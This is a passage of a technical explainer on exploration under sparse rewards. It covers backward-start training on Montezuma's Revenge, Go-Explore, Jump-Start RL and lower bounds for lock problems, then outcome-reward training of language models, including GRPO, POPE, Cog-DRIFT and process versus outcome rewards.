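The threshold can be as low as 20% because the agent only needs enough successes to learn from. In the 20-step lock, an untrained agent would pass the threshold with one or two actions left, because choosing at random succeeds in 50% and 25% of episodes. With three actions left, the rate is 12.5%, so the agent would have to learn something before it could pass. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time and the start moves back one step, its success rate drops to about 10%, whereas moving back five steps would cut it to 0.6%. An agent that only just passes the threshold when starting from the first step still needs more training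 to become reliable.

### The blind cliff walk

Salimans and Chen first tested the algorithm on the *blind cliff walk*, a visible lock with N steps. A wrong action drops the agent off a cliff, and the agent has to start over.

Suppose the agent starts k steps from the end and already knows the last k − 1 actions. It tosses a coin for the unknown action. On average it falls once, which takes one action, and then walks k steps to the reward. This stage therefore takes k + 1 actions on average, and all the stages together take

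2 + 3 + … + (N + 1) = N(N + 3)/2.

For N = 20 this is 230 actions, compared with 2,097,150 for an agent that always starts at the beginning and tosses a coin at every step. The total is quadratic because both the number of stages and the length of each stage grow with N. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), an earlier account of the same work, describes the learning time as linear in N. That is correct for the agent that starts closer to the reward if we count episodes, since it plays 2N on average.

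The experiment used a standard policy-gradient method and measured how many steps it took to learn a policy that solves the task with 95% probability. Over 20 runs, Salimans and Chen found that this number grew exponentially with the task's length when every episode began in the first state, and quadratically when the start moved back from the end. The difference arises because the gradient is much larger when an episode starts near the reward. In the 20-step lock, the gradient for the last action is 2^(−21) when the episode begins at the first step and 1/4 when it begins at the last.

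### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding enemies and traps. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, then jump over a skull and climb up to a key. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports that the agent takes about 70 decisions to reach the key. A 70-step lock with two choices per step would have about 10^21 sequences. The key is much easier to find than the correct sequence for such a lock, because many different sequences reach the key.

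Salimans and Chen recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The demonstration lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points, less than a tenth of the high scores that expert players report. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It mostly followed the demonstration, but it picked up more diamonds and used a key that reappears after some time, which the researchers had not known about.

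Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and about 50 billion frames, which is at least 26 years of play at normal speed. This was too much computation for Salimans and Chen to repeat often enough to measure how consistently the method worked, and OpenAI mentions that some runs never learned the game.

The game is deterministic, and the score of 74,500 came from a policy with little randomness. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action with 25% probability at every frame, a test known as *sticky actions*, the average score fell to about 10,000. Taking random actions 1% of the time reduced it to 8,400. The agent had therefore learned to play well mainly near the demonstrated path.

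The method also failed on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the full sequence of starting points. An agent that starts earlier in the recording rarely reaches exactly the states it trained on, so it has to apply what it learned to slightly different ones. Salimans and Chen suspected that this was harder in Gravitar and Pitfall because the screens are more difficult to read.

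### Three related methods

Other methods also let the agent explore from states it could not easily reach by itself, but they require different things from the designer.

| Method | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Moving the start back | A demonstration and a simulator that can restore saved states |
| Go-Explore | A simulator that can restore saved states and a rule for grouping similar ones |
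| Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning | A guide policy that often reaches useful states |
| Locks of growing length | Shorter tasks with their own rewards and the same right actions |

**Go-Explore** finds its own demonstrations. It keeps an archive of states it has visited, restores one of them, takes up to 100 random actions from there and adds any new states to the archive. To limit the archive's size, the 2019 version shrinks each screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens with the same small image as one state.

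*Go-Explore* suggests two reasons why exploration bonuses alone do poorly in such games. After using up the bonuses along one path, an agent may move to another area and forget how to get back. Random actions can also keep it from reaching a distant state. Restoring a saved state avoids both problems.

The agent still needs to know which saved states are promising. In the visible lock, it could continue from the furthest point it had reached and would need about two tries per step. In the blind lock, nothing distinguishes a saved state on the right path from any other. The agent would still have to check half a million complete sequences on average, although starting from saved states would reduce the actions needed per sequence from 20 to about two.

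The search produces action sequences that work only if nothing unexpected happens, so a second phase uses Salimans and Chen's algorithm to train a policy from them. Training succeeded in only 40% of attempts with one sequence, but in all five runs with ten. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, without human demonstrations.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves. The policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

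**Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning** uses an existing guide policy for the first steps of each episode and the policy in training for the rest, so it does not need to restore states. As the policy in training improves, it takes over earlier, until it plays the whole episode. The guide can come from demonstrations, earlier training or a hand-written program. Continuing to train the guide itself often works badly with methods that also learn a value function, because the untrained value function gives poor feedback, which makes the policy lose abilities it already had.

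Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a simplified version of the method needs only polynomially many episodes if the guide reaches the right states often enough. Specifically, at every step, the best policy must be at most C times as likely as the guide to be in any given state. The bound on the number of episodes grows with C². For the 20-step lock, C is 7.4 if the guide is right 90% of the time at each step, but 524,288 if it chooses by coin toss. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a shorter search than the original if the guide has no information about the right actions.

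In one experiment, a simulated robot had to use camera images to lift any object from a table. With 20 demonstrations, the method succeeded 91% of the time, while QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning given the same demonstrations as stored experience, never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, both reached 92%, so the guide helped most when there were few demonstrations. A guide that stands still can make learning slower than random exploration does.

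Uchendu and colleagues also let the guide hand over at a random step in each episode. The agent learned more slowly at first but usually ended at about the same level on the robot tasks. Salimans and Chen found it vital to move the start back gradually. The length of the task may explain the difference. In the 20-step lock, random starts would raise the average from 40 episodes to at most 800, because only one episode in 20 would start at the step the agent needs. A 15-minute game has thousands of possible starting points.

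With **locks of growing length**, the agent learns the solution from the front. It first solves a one-step lock, then a two-step lock that begins with the same right action, and so on. Gogineni, Xu and colleagues (2020) analysed this approach in *TorsionNet*, as part of work on predicting the shapes of molecules. They showed that for locks of up to T steps, with A actions at each step, random exploration needs on the order of AT³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 2^T when the agent starts with the longest lock. For T = 20 and A = 2, that is 16,000 compared with about a million.

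The designer has to supply a reward for every shorter lock, which amounts to rewarding a milestone after each step. Each longer lock must also keep the correct actions of the shorter ones. If adding a step changes some of these actions, the agent has to search for them again, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions changed.

### Random restarts and a lock that defeats them

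Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot. *Go-Explore* describes a debate about whether research on Atari games should allow it, and argues that this depends on the purpose of the research. If only the final policy has to handle randomness, training can use anything the simulator offers, but an agent that learns in the real world has to handle randomness during training too.

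Even with a simulator, the designer may have no demonstration and may be able to start the agent only in random states partway through the task. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, studied how much this helps an agent that has a list of candidate policies that includes the best possible one. Before each episode, the agent chooses a step, and the environment draws a state for that step from a fixed reset distribution μ. Li obtained the paper's results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro.

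The main assumption is that μ covers every likely next state. For any state x, action a and next state x′,

P(x′ | x, a) ≤ C μ(x′),

where P is the probability of moving to x′. Even if C is at most 8, the number of episodes can grow exponentially with √H. If the assumption only limits how much more often a complete policy visits a state than μ does, it can grow exponentially with H itself. (Both lower bounds cover deterministic algorithms that have to return a policy from the list.)

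The proof of the √H bound uses a lock with a repeating key. With H = 400, an episode has 20 blocks of 20 actions, and the same 20-action key is correct in every block. As in the earlier lock with images that never repeat, the agent can't recognise its state. A random restart puts it in a "real" state with probability 1/8 and in a "decoy" with probability 1/2. Otherwise, its actions no longer matter.

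From a real state in block k, the agent earns the reward with probability 4^(−k) if it finishes the block correctly, and never if it makes a mistake. From a decoy, it earns the reward with probability 4^(−k−1) if it makes a mistake. If it finishes the block correctly instead, it reaches a real state at the start of the next block, where it has to play the whole key to earn anything.

Suppose the agent starts at the last step of a block and tries to learn the right action there, as Salimans and Chen's agent would. The right action earns the reward from real states, which adds 1/8 × 4^(−k) to the success rate. The wrong action earns it from decoys, which adds 1/2 × 4^(−k−1), the same amount. The agent can detect a difference only if it also plays the next 20 actions correctly, so it has to guess the whole key, which takes on the order of a million episodes.

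The decoys in the last block give no reward, so the right action does raise the success rate there. But the increase is only 4^(−20)/8, which would take more than 10^24 episodes to detect.

Restarts from a demonstration avoid this problem because they all lie on a path known to succeed. Older algorithms that use random restarts also need only polynomially many episodes if the list of candidate policies is *complete*, which roughly means that improving any policy on the list gives another policy on the list.

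Li also gives an algorithm that nearly matches the √H bound. It works backwards in blocks of √H steps and learns each block as a whole, which takes on the order of A^√H episodes per block. Errors from imperfect coverage then multiply only at the boundaries between blocks, whereas an algorithm that works back one step at a time can multiply its error by C at every step.

### Where the games stand now

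The score of 74,500 was a record in 2018, but later methods have done much better. The table shows average scores with sticky actions.

| Method | Help during training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen, 2018 | Human demonstration, saved states | 10,000 | Not learned |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Saved states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Saved states, knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
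| Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026 | Saved states | 196,312 | 101,972 |

The "knowledge of the game" in the third row includes the player's position and room number, which Ecoffet and colleagues used to group similar states. Their policies beat the human world record of 1.2 million points on Montezuma's Revenge. The maximum on Pitfall is 112,000 points.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, came close to that maximum without such knowledge. Their method runs many copies of the game with random actions. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, or, if several are tied, from the one with the least familiar screen. Salimans and Chen's algorithm then turns the best recordings into a policy. This step takes far more computation than finding the recordings.

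Mhammedi and Cohan did make a few changes to the games for the search. In Pitfall, for example, they switched off the timer while exploring and treated any loss of points as a failure.

Without saved states or demonstrations, these games are still difficult. Lintunen and Machado built Wayfarer, an agent that learns reusable skills for reaching distant parts of a game. In October 2026, they reported that, among agents that learn from a single continuous stream of play, Wayfarer had the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games. But they know of no such agent, including their own, that has scored above zero on Pitfall.

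## Language models trained on final-answer rewards

A language model solving a maths problem has far more possible action sequences than an agent playing Pitfall. Each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word, to the model's text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes the state as the problem plus the text so far, and the reward as typically zero until the text is complete. With an *outcome reward*, the finished solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong.

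Training language models with final-answer rewards has greatly improved how well they reason about mathematics, although it would seem hopeless judging by the number of possible sequences alone. If the model can choose among 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens. The texts form a tree, so seeing the state does not shorten the search.

### Why the search is usually short

Before this training, developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and usually then on examples of good answers. At any point in a solution, the resulting *base model* gives nearly all its probability to a few plausible tokens, rather than choosing tokens at random. Its success probability p on a problem is the total probability of all the texts, possibly very many, that end in the right answer.

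A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt needs an average of 1/p attempts to get its first success, regardless of how many texts are possible, as in the blind lock example. If p is 20%, the average is five attempts.

The success probability p is specific to one model and one problem, and an average over many problems can hide the difficult ones. Suppose a model solves half of its training problems with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability one in a million. Its average accuracy is about 25%, but it needs two attempts on average to solve one of the easier problems and a million to solve one of the harder ones. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved fewer than half of the problems in a common training set when given 32 attempts at each.

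If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.02 per attempt, 32 attempts will all fail about half the time, so 32 failures don't show that p is zero.

### When every answer in a group is wrong

The most common training method for these models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, and each solution i receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average:

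A_i = r_i − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G)/G.

Training raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in solutions with a negative advantage. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out.

If all G solutions sampled for a problem are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it only multiplies zero. The advantages are also 0 if all the solutions are right, so the model learns only from groups with mixed results.

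If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 99% at p = 0.5, about 8% at p = 0.01 and 0.08% at p = 0.0001. Larger groups are more likely to contain both but use more attempts. Eight groups of eight are together as likely to contain a success as one group of 64.

One success is usually not enough, because each update changes the model only a little. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game. When the right action was rare, each training run either learned it everywhere or not at all. Before training, they calculated the expected number of groups containing a success, and they could use it to predict which runs would learn the action. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning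 it.

If p is 0.001, for example, 1.6% of groups of 16 contain a success, so 35 successful groups take about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. The first success takes only 1,000 attempts on average. Changing the learning rate, the optimiser or the model size moved the threshold of 35, but the number of successful groups still predicted the outcome. The 20-step lock behaves similarly under REINFORCE with a small learning rate.

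### Four methods that stayed at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether more elaborate training methods can teach a model a task at which it never succeeds before training. The task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model receives the graph's connections, the central node and the node at the end of one branch. It can reason in writing before it gives the path between those two nodes, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the whole path is correct.

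In the hard version, the graph had ten branches of length ten. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A program that followed a randomly chosen branch without mistakes would succeed one time in ten, so the model's lack of success must come partly from mistakes in following branches.

Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO** used only the outcome reward, with groups of five solutions.
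- **VinePPO** gives each step of a solution its own advantage. It has the model finish the solution three times from before the step and three times from after it, and compares the success rates.
- **Progress Rewards** works similarly, but a different model, the *prover*, finishes the solutions. The method adds the result to the outcome-based advantage.
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** trains the model to get at least one of N attempts right, which should encourage it to try different approaches.

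None of the four methods solved any test problems. Each run lasted up to 1,000 rounds of training or 24 hours. VinePPO and Progress Rewards take about five times as long per round, and they ran for about five times longer. But all four methods learned a smaller graph with three branches of length three, where the base model's initial success rate was about 20%.

The step rewards were no denser than the outcome reward. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it, and both rates were zero because no completion ever succeeded. Even a step that made progress would get an advantage of zero. In the 20-step lock, a correct first action only doubles the tiny chance of success for an agent that chooses by coin toss, so three trial completions from each point would almost certainly all fail.

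Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning does change the model after failures. It makes the failed texts less likely, with larger updates the more often the model fails. But there are so many possible texts that ruling out a wrong one gives almost no information about which are right. The large updates made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

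### Why better provers did not help

A prover that sometimes succeeds can provide non-zero step rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two models that could already solve the hard graphs, one with about 65% accuracy and the other with about 85%, and used them as provers for the original model. With these provers, about 50% and 60% of the steps had a non-zero advantage, respectively. The original model still solved none of the hard graphs, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words.

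Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps a skilled prover may be useless to a model that can't carry out the rest of the plan.

The provers may also have been too strong. Progress Rewards works badly with a prover that can recover from almost any mistake, because its success rate hardly drops after a bad step. The prover in these experiments was the best of four attempts by the trained model. If the four attempts were independent and all graphs equally hard, a model with 65% accuracy would give a prover with 98% accuracy.

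These step rewards are potential-based shaping, with the prover's success rate as the potential. Every failed solution to a given problem therefore gets the same total reward, whether it nearly succeeded or was nonsense. The rewards can guide the model only if it learns from each step separately, and that guidance then depends on how the step changes the prover's success rate.

### Easier problems of the right kind

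With plain Dr. GRPO, the model learned to solve the hard graphs when half of its training problems were smaller graphs, with five branches of length five. It could sometimes solve the smaller graphs, so it received rewards from them, and what it learned carried over to the hard ones. The prover whose reinforcement learning used only the smaller graphs reached 65% accuracy on the hard graphs, which reduced the expected number of attempts to solve one to about 1.5.

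Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to examine two branches and then answer, which rarely works when there are ten. With five branches of length two, it could look up the answer in the list and never learned to go back after following a wrong branch. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half.

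A designer may not know in advance which easy problems teach the right skill. When Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model on an equal mix of all four kinds of graph, it learned to solve every kind, so including the useful kind in the mix was enough. This resembles the locks of growing length in the previous section, where each lock had to share its correct actions with the next longer one.

On maths problems, however, Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set made a model worse at solving the hard ones. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row and trained it on 256 of them. After training on these alone, the model solved them in 13.6% of attempts. Adding 256 easier problems lowered this to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%.

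They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which a model learning from its own attempts tends to keep improving on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of problems where it earns none. In a smaller experiment, they trained the model on only one hard problem and one easy one. Compared with training on the hard problem alone, adding a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while adding an unrelated but similarly easy problem slowed it greatly.

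The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The five-branch graphs require the same procedure as the ten-branch ones, whereas two maths problems may have little in common. The starting points also differed, because Prakash and Buvanesh's model received no reward on the hard graphs and so had no progress on them to lose.

When Qu and colleagues measured the base model again on their hard problems, it solved them in 0.57% of attempts. A problem with this success probability has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. At that rate, about 11 of every 256 groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, which explains how training on the hard problems alone could work.

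### Partial solutions as guidance

Qu and colleagues first tried several general ways to make the model explore more. A bonus for spreading probability over more tokens made the model's choices increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems. Allowing larger updates after rare successes had much the same effect.

They also trained the model to maximise *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

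k(1 − p)^(k−1) × (the gradient of p).

When p is near zero, the new objective multiplies the ordinary gradient by about k. But if all the attempts fail, the estimated gradient is zero, so multiplying it by k has no effect. In the experiments, larger values of k gave worse results.

POPE starts the model closer to the answer. For each hard problem, the model receives the beginning of a human-written solution and an instruction to continue from there. This beginning is the shortest of several tried from which the base model succeeded at least once. If none worked, it is a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this guidance.

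Salimans and Chen's algorithm for Montezuma's Revenge moves the starting point back during training. POPE doesn't, so the model has to learn to solve the original problem from the beginning without intermediate stages.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. The hard problems were used for training, and HMMT 2025 is a separate set of competition problems.

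| Training problems | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 37.2 |
| Hard and 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3 | 38.9 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

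Guidance mostly removed the harm from adding easy problems. Without easy problems, guidance raised single-attempt accuracy by only two percentage points but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by ten points. On HMMT, adding 256 easy problems helped about as much as adding guidance, and doing both helped only slightly more.

Training the model to copy the human solutions worked much worse. The resulting model solved 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt, and its accuracy on HMMT fell to 24.5%, below the base model's. Human solutions are written in a different style from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them disrupted abilities the model already had.

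Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a partial solution helps the model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over earlier steps while solving a guided problem, so it also practises from situations it could reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or restate any of the guidance. It then solved more problems with guidance and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

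### Rewriting the question

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) needs only the final answer to each hard problem, whereas POPE needs a partial solution. It uses a language model to rewrite each problem in three easier formats: multiple choice with four options, multiple choice with ten, and a version that reveals part of the answer. If the answer is 101, the third format might show "1__", which leaves 100 possibilities. Each problem starts with four options and moves to the next format once the model being trained gets at least half of its attempts right, ending with the original question.

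When a problem comes with four answer options, the model must write out the answer rather than the option's letter, but it can still earn the reward 25% of the time by guessing, without solving the problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was right 33.8% of the time when given four options on problems it had failed 64 times in a row. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, about two thirds of its correct answers were guesses.

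Lucky guesses may explain why the model learned more from harder formats. In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Prasad and colleagues collected the model's successful solutions in each format and trained it to imitate them. It solved 11.1% of the original questions after training on four choices, 15.5% after ten choices and 18.9% after partly revealed answers. A combination of formats worked better on new problems than any single format.

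In the main experiment, the full method raised accuracy on a set of these hard problems from zero to 10.1% for Qwen and 8.6% for Meta's Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. Average accuracy over six sets of questions, including the hard ones, rose from 35.9% to 40.9% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 17.7% for Llama.

After ordinary GRPO training on the original questions, Qwen scored 6.4% on the hard problems and Llama scored zero. The training also made Qwen worse at other problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, fell from 46.9% to 31.9%. Chen, Prasad and colleagues suggest Qwen may have learned too much from a few rare successes. They also mention earlier evidence that Qwen models can improve even when rewards carry no information, so a gain for Qwen alone is weak evidence that a training method works.

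Another drawback of selecting problems by repeated failure is that some of them are unsolvable. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen failed 64 times, a stronger model judged only 5,922 to be complete and answerable. The others included questions that referred to a missing figure. When the stronger model tried to solve all 8,922, its most common answer matched the official one for only 958, partly because some official answers were wrong. Training used these 958 problems. A low success rate can therefore mean that the reward is faulty, in which case more exploration won't help.

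### New abilities or more reliable ones

Chen, Prasad and colleagues describe a debate about whether outcome rewards teach a model anything new. One view is that training mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, so accuracy on a single attempt rises but the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts doesn't. The other is that training can also combine existing skills into new ones.

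Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after training for a large k. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so making it more reliable on that problem hardly changes pass@128. An increase in pass@128 has to come mainly from problems the base model almost never solves.

With Cog-DRIFT, Qwen's pass@128 rose by 3.3 percentage points on each of two AIME competitions and by 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each AIME has 30 problems and GPQA Diamond has 198, so the model solved one more problem in each competition and four more science questions. These gains support the view that the model learned something new, but they are too small to confirm it.

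The star graphs give clearer evidence. The base model never solved a hard graph during training when the training set had no smaller graphs, but it learned to solve hard graphs once smaller ones were added. Training used only outcome rewards, and the test graphs were not in the training set.

The distinction is partly a matter of degree. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the right answer is rarely impossible. Chen, Prasad and colleagues point out that even an untrained model would achieve nearly perfect pass@k if k were as large as the number of possible texts. In practice, p has to be large enough for the number of attempts available.

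### Rewarding the steps of a solution

Process rewards score each step of a solution. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Lightman and colleagues introduced this approach at scale in 2023 by having people judge individual reasoning steps. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers replaced them with automatic estimates, for example by completing a solution several times from each step and counting the successes. The survey mentions a later finding that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

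Human judgements add information even when p is near zero, while labels estimated from final answers add none until some completion succeeds.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the amounts of data needed to learn from outcomes and from step rewards differ only by a polynomial factor in the horizon H. Many researchers had assumed that learning from outcomes must require far more data. The main result is about *offline* learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't collect more. Each record contains the states, the actions and the total reward. The total is a sum of step rewards that the agent can't see, each of which depends only on the current state and action.

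The method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then gives them to an ordinary offline learning algorithm. A single total can't show which step earned it, but many episodes that share some of their steps can. With n episodes, the error in estimating the value of a policy is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C log|R| / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the recorded data to take some action in some state at a given step.

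A blind lock with 20 steps could pay one point for each right action, with the number of the current step as the state. If the records come from an agent that chose each action by tossing a coin, every action appears in half of the episodes, so C is 2 for the policy that plays the key. Only one episode in 1,048,576 contains the whole key, but the agent can work out the value of each action from the episodes' total rewards without seeing the whole key.

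### Why an all-or-nothing reward is different

The original lock gives a reward only if all 20 actions are right. This reward isn't a sum of per-step rewards, so Jia and colleagues' theorem no longer applies when the state is just the step number. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) proved that with such rewards, any offline method may need on the order of 2^H episodes, even if C is at most 2 and nothing is random. For H = 20, their lower bound is 262,144 episodes for getting within 1/8 of the best possible success probability.

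The theorem applies again if the state also records whether all actions so far were right, because the reward then depends only on the last state and action. But an agent that chooses actions by coin toss gets every action right in only one episode out of 1,048,576. C is therefore 1,048,576 instead of 2, and the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

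Text is like the second version. Because the state contains everything written so far, the theorem always applies to a final reward, but Jia and colleagues note that covering the states and actions then essentially means covering whole texts. Suppose the data come from the base model, and the target policy writes the same solutions as the base model but leaves out the wrong ones. It produces each right solution 1/p times as often as the base model does, and no partial solution becomes more likely by a larger factor, so the coefficient C is 1/p.

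C is 5 for a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, and a million for one it solves once in a million attempts. In the first case, outcome rewards are enough to learn from a moderate amount of data. The theorem compares two kinds of reward for the same data, and it doesn't provide a way to find right answers that the data lack.

Ren and Xie also determined how many more episodes an agent needs when the total reward is a sum and the agent sees only the total. An offline agent with good coverage needs about H⁴/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the best policy. When the reward is visible at every step, the known lower bound is on the order of H³/ε². The extra factor of H arises even in a deterministic chain with two actions per step, where the agent has only the rewards to learn.

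### Learning from outcomes while exploring

An agent that collects its own data can do better than one that relies on existing data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case that uses only total rewards. Before each round, it chooses the most optimistic pair of reward and value functions that still fits the data reasonably well. It then follows the resulting policy for part of an episode and a fixed policy for the rest, switching at a different point each time.

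The number of episodes grows as C_cov × dH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. The *coverability* C_cov is the smallest coverage coefficient that any data distribution could achieve against all the policies under consideration. The agent doesn't need to start with such data.

In the visible lock, coverability is at most 4, because each step has two states with two actions in each. Data from an agent that chooses actions by coin toss has a coverage coefficient of 1,048,576, but an agent that explores well can collect data with much better coverage. In a 20-step tree, the last step has 1,048,576 state-action pairs, and no distribution can cover all of them well, so the coverability, C_cov, is 1,048,576 if every policy is a candidate. The same problem arises with text, so this algorithm doesn't replace a good base model.

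Chen, Jia and colleagues also found a task that takes exponentially fewer episodes to learn with process rewards. The task has only two steps, the agent knows how its actions change the state, and the rewards follow a formula with d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the agent sees the reward for each step. If it sees only the sum of the two rewards, the required number grows exponentially with d.

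A variant of the lock shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent makes all 20 choices in a single action and receives two rewards. The first is the number of right choices. The second is the number of wrong ones, plus one extra point if every choice was right. The total is 21 for the key and 20 for every other action. An agent that sees the first reward separately finds the key in fewer than 12 episodes on average, while one that sees only the total needs 524,288.5, as in the blind lock.

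This doesn't contradict the positive results, which measure a task's difficulty by coverage. Coverage is good when the agent has seen, or can efficiently reach, the states and actions that matter, and both Jia and colleagues' theorem and the online algorithm rely on this. The variant above has more than a million possible actions, so coverage is poor. Process rewards still help because they follow a simple pattern that lets the agent draw conclusions about actions it has never tried, but adding the rewards together hides that pattern.

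### Step rewards computed from outcomes

Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards like those in Progress Rewards, which are calculated from trial completions by another policy. They proved that the best policy stays the same if each step's reward is its advantage under any fixed policy, which is that policy's success rate after the step minus its success rate before it. Using only the success rate after each step can give a worse policy the highest total reward.

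Suppose a solution has two steps, and the completions come from a policy that chooses at random. If the first step goes left, the solution succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever comes next. If it goes right, one second step always succeeds and the other always fails, so random completions succeed half the time. The best plan is to go right and then choose the second step that succeeds.

Adding up success rates gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for going left and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for the best plan, so going left appears better. The success rate before the first step is 0.65, so the advantages are 0.15 and 0 for going left, a total of 0.15, and −0.15 and 0.5 for the best plan, a total of 0.35.

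The theorem guarantees the right goal only if the estimated advantages are accurate enough, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will reach that goal. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, the model never produced a correct answer, even with step rewards from successful provers.

Step rewards helped when the base model already succeeded sometimes. On the graphs with three branches, VinePPO needed fewer rounds of training than Dr. GRPO, although each round took longer. It used the successful attempts to identify the steps that mattered.
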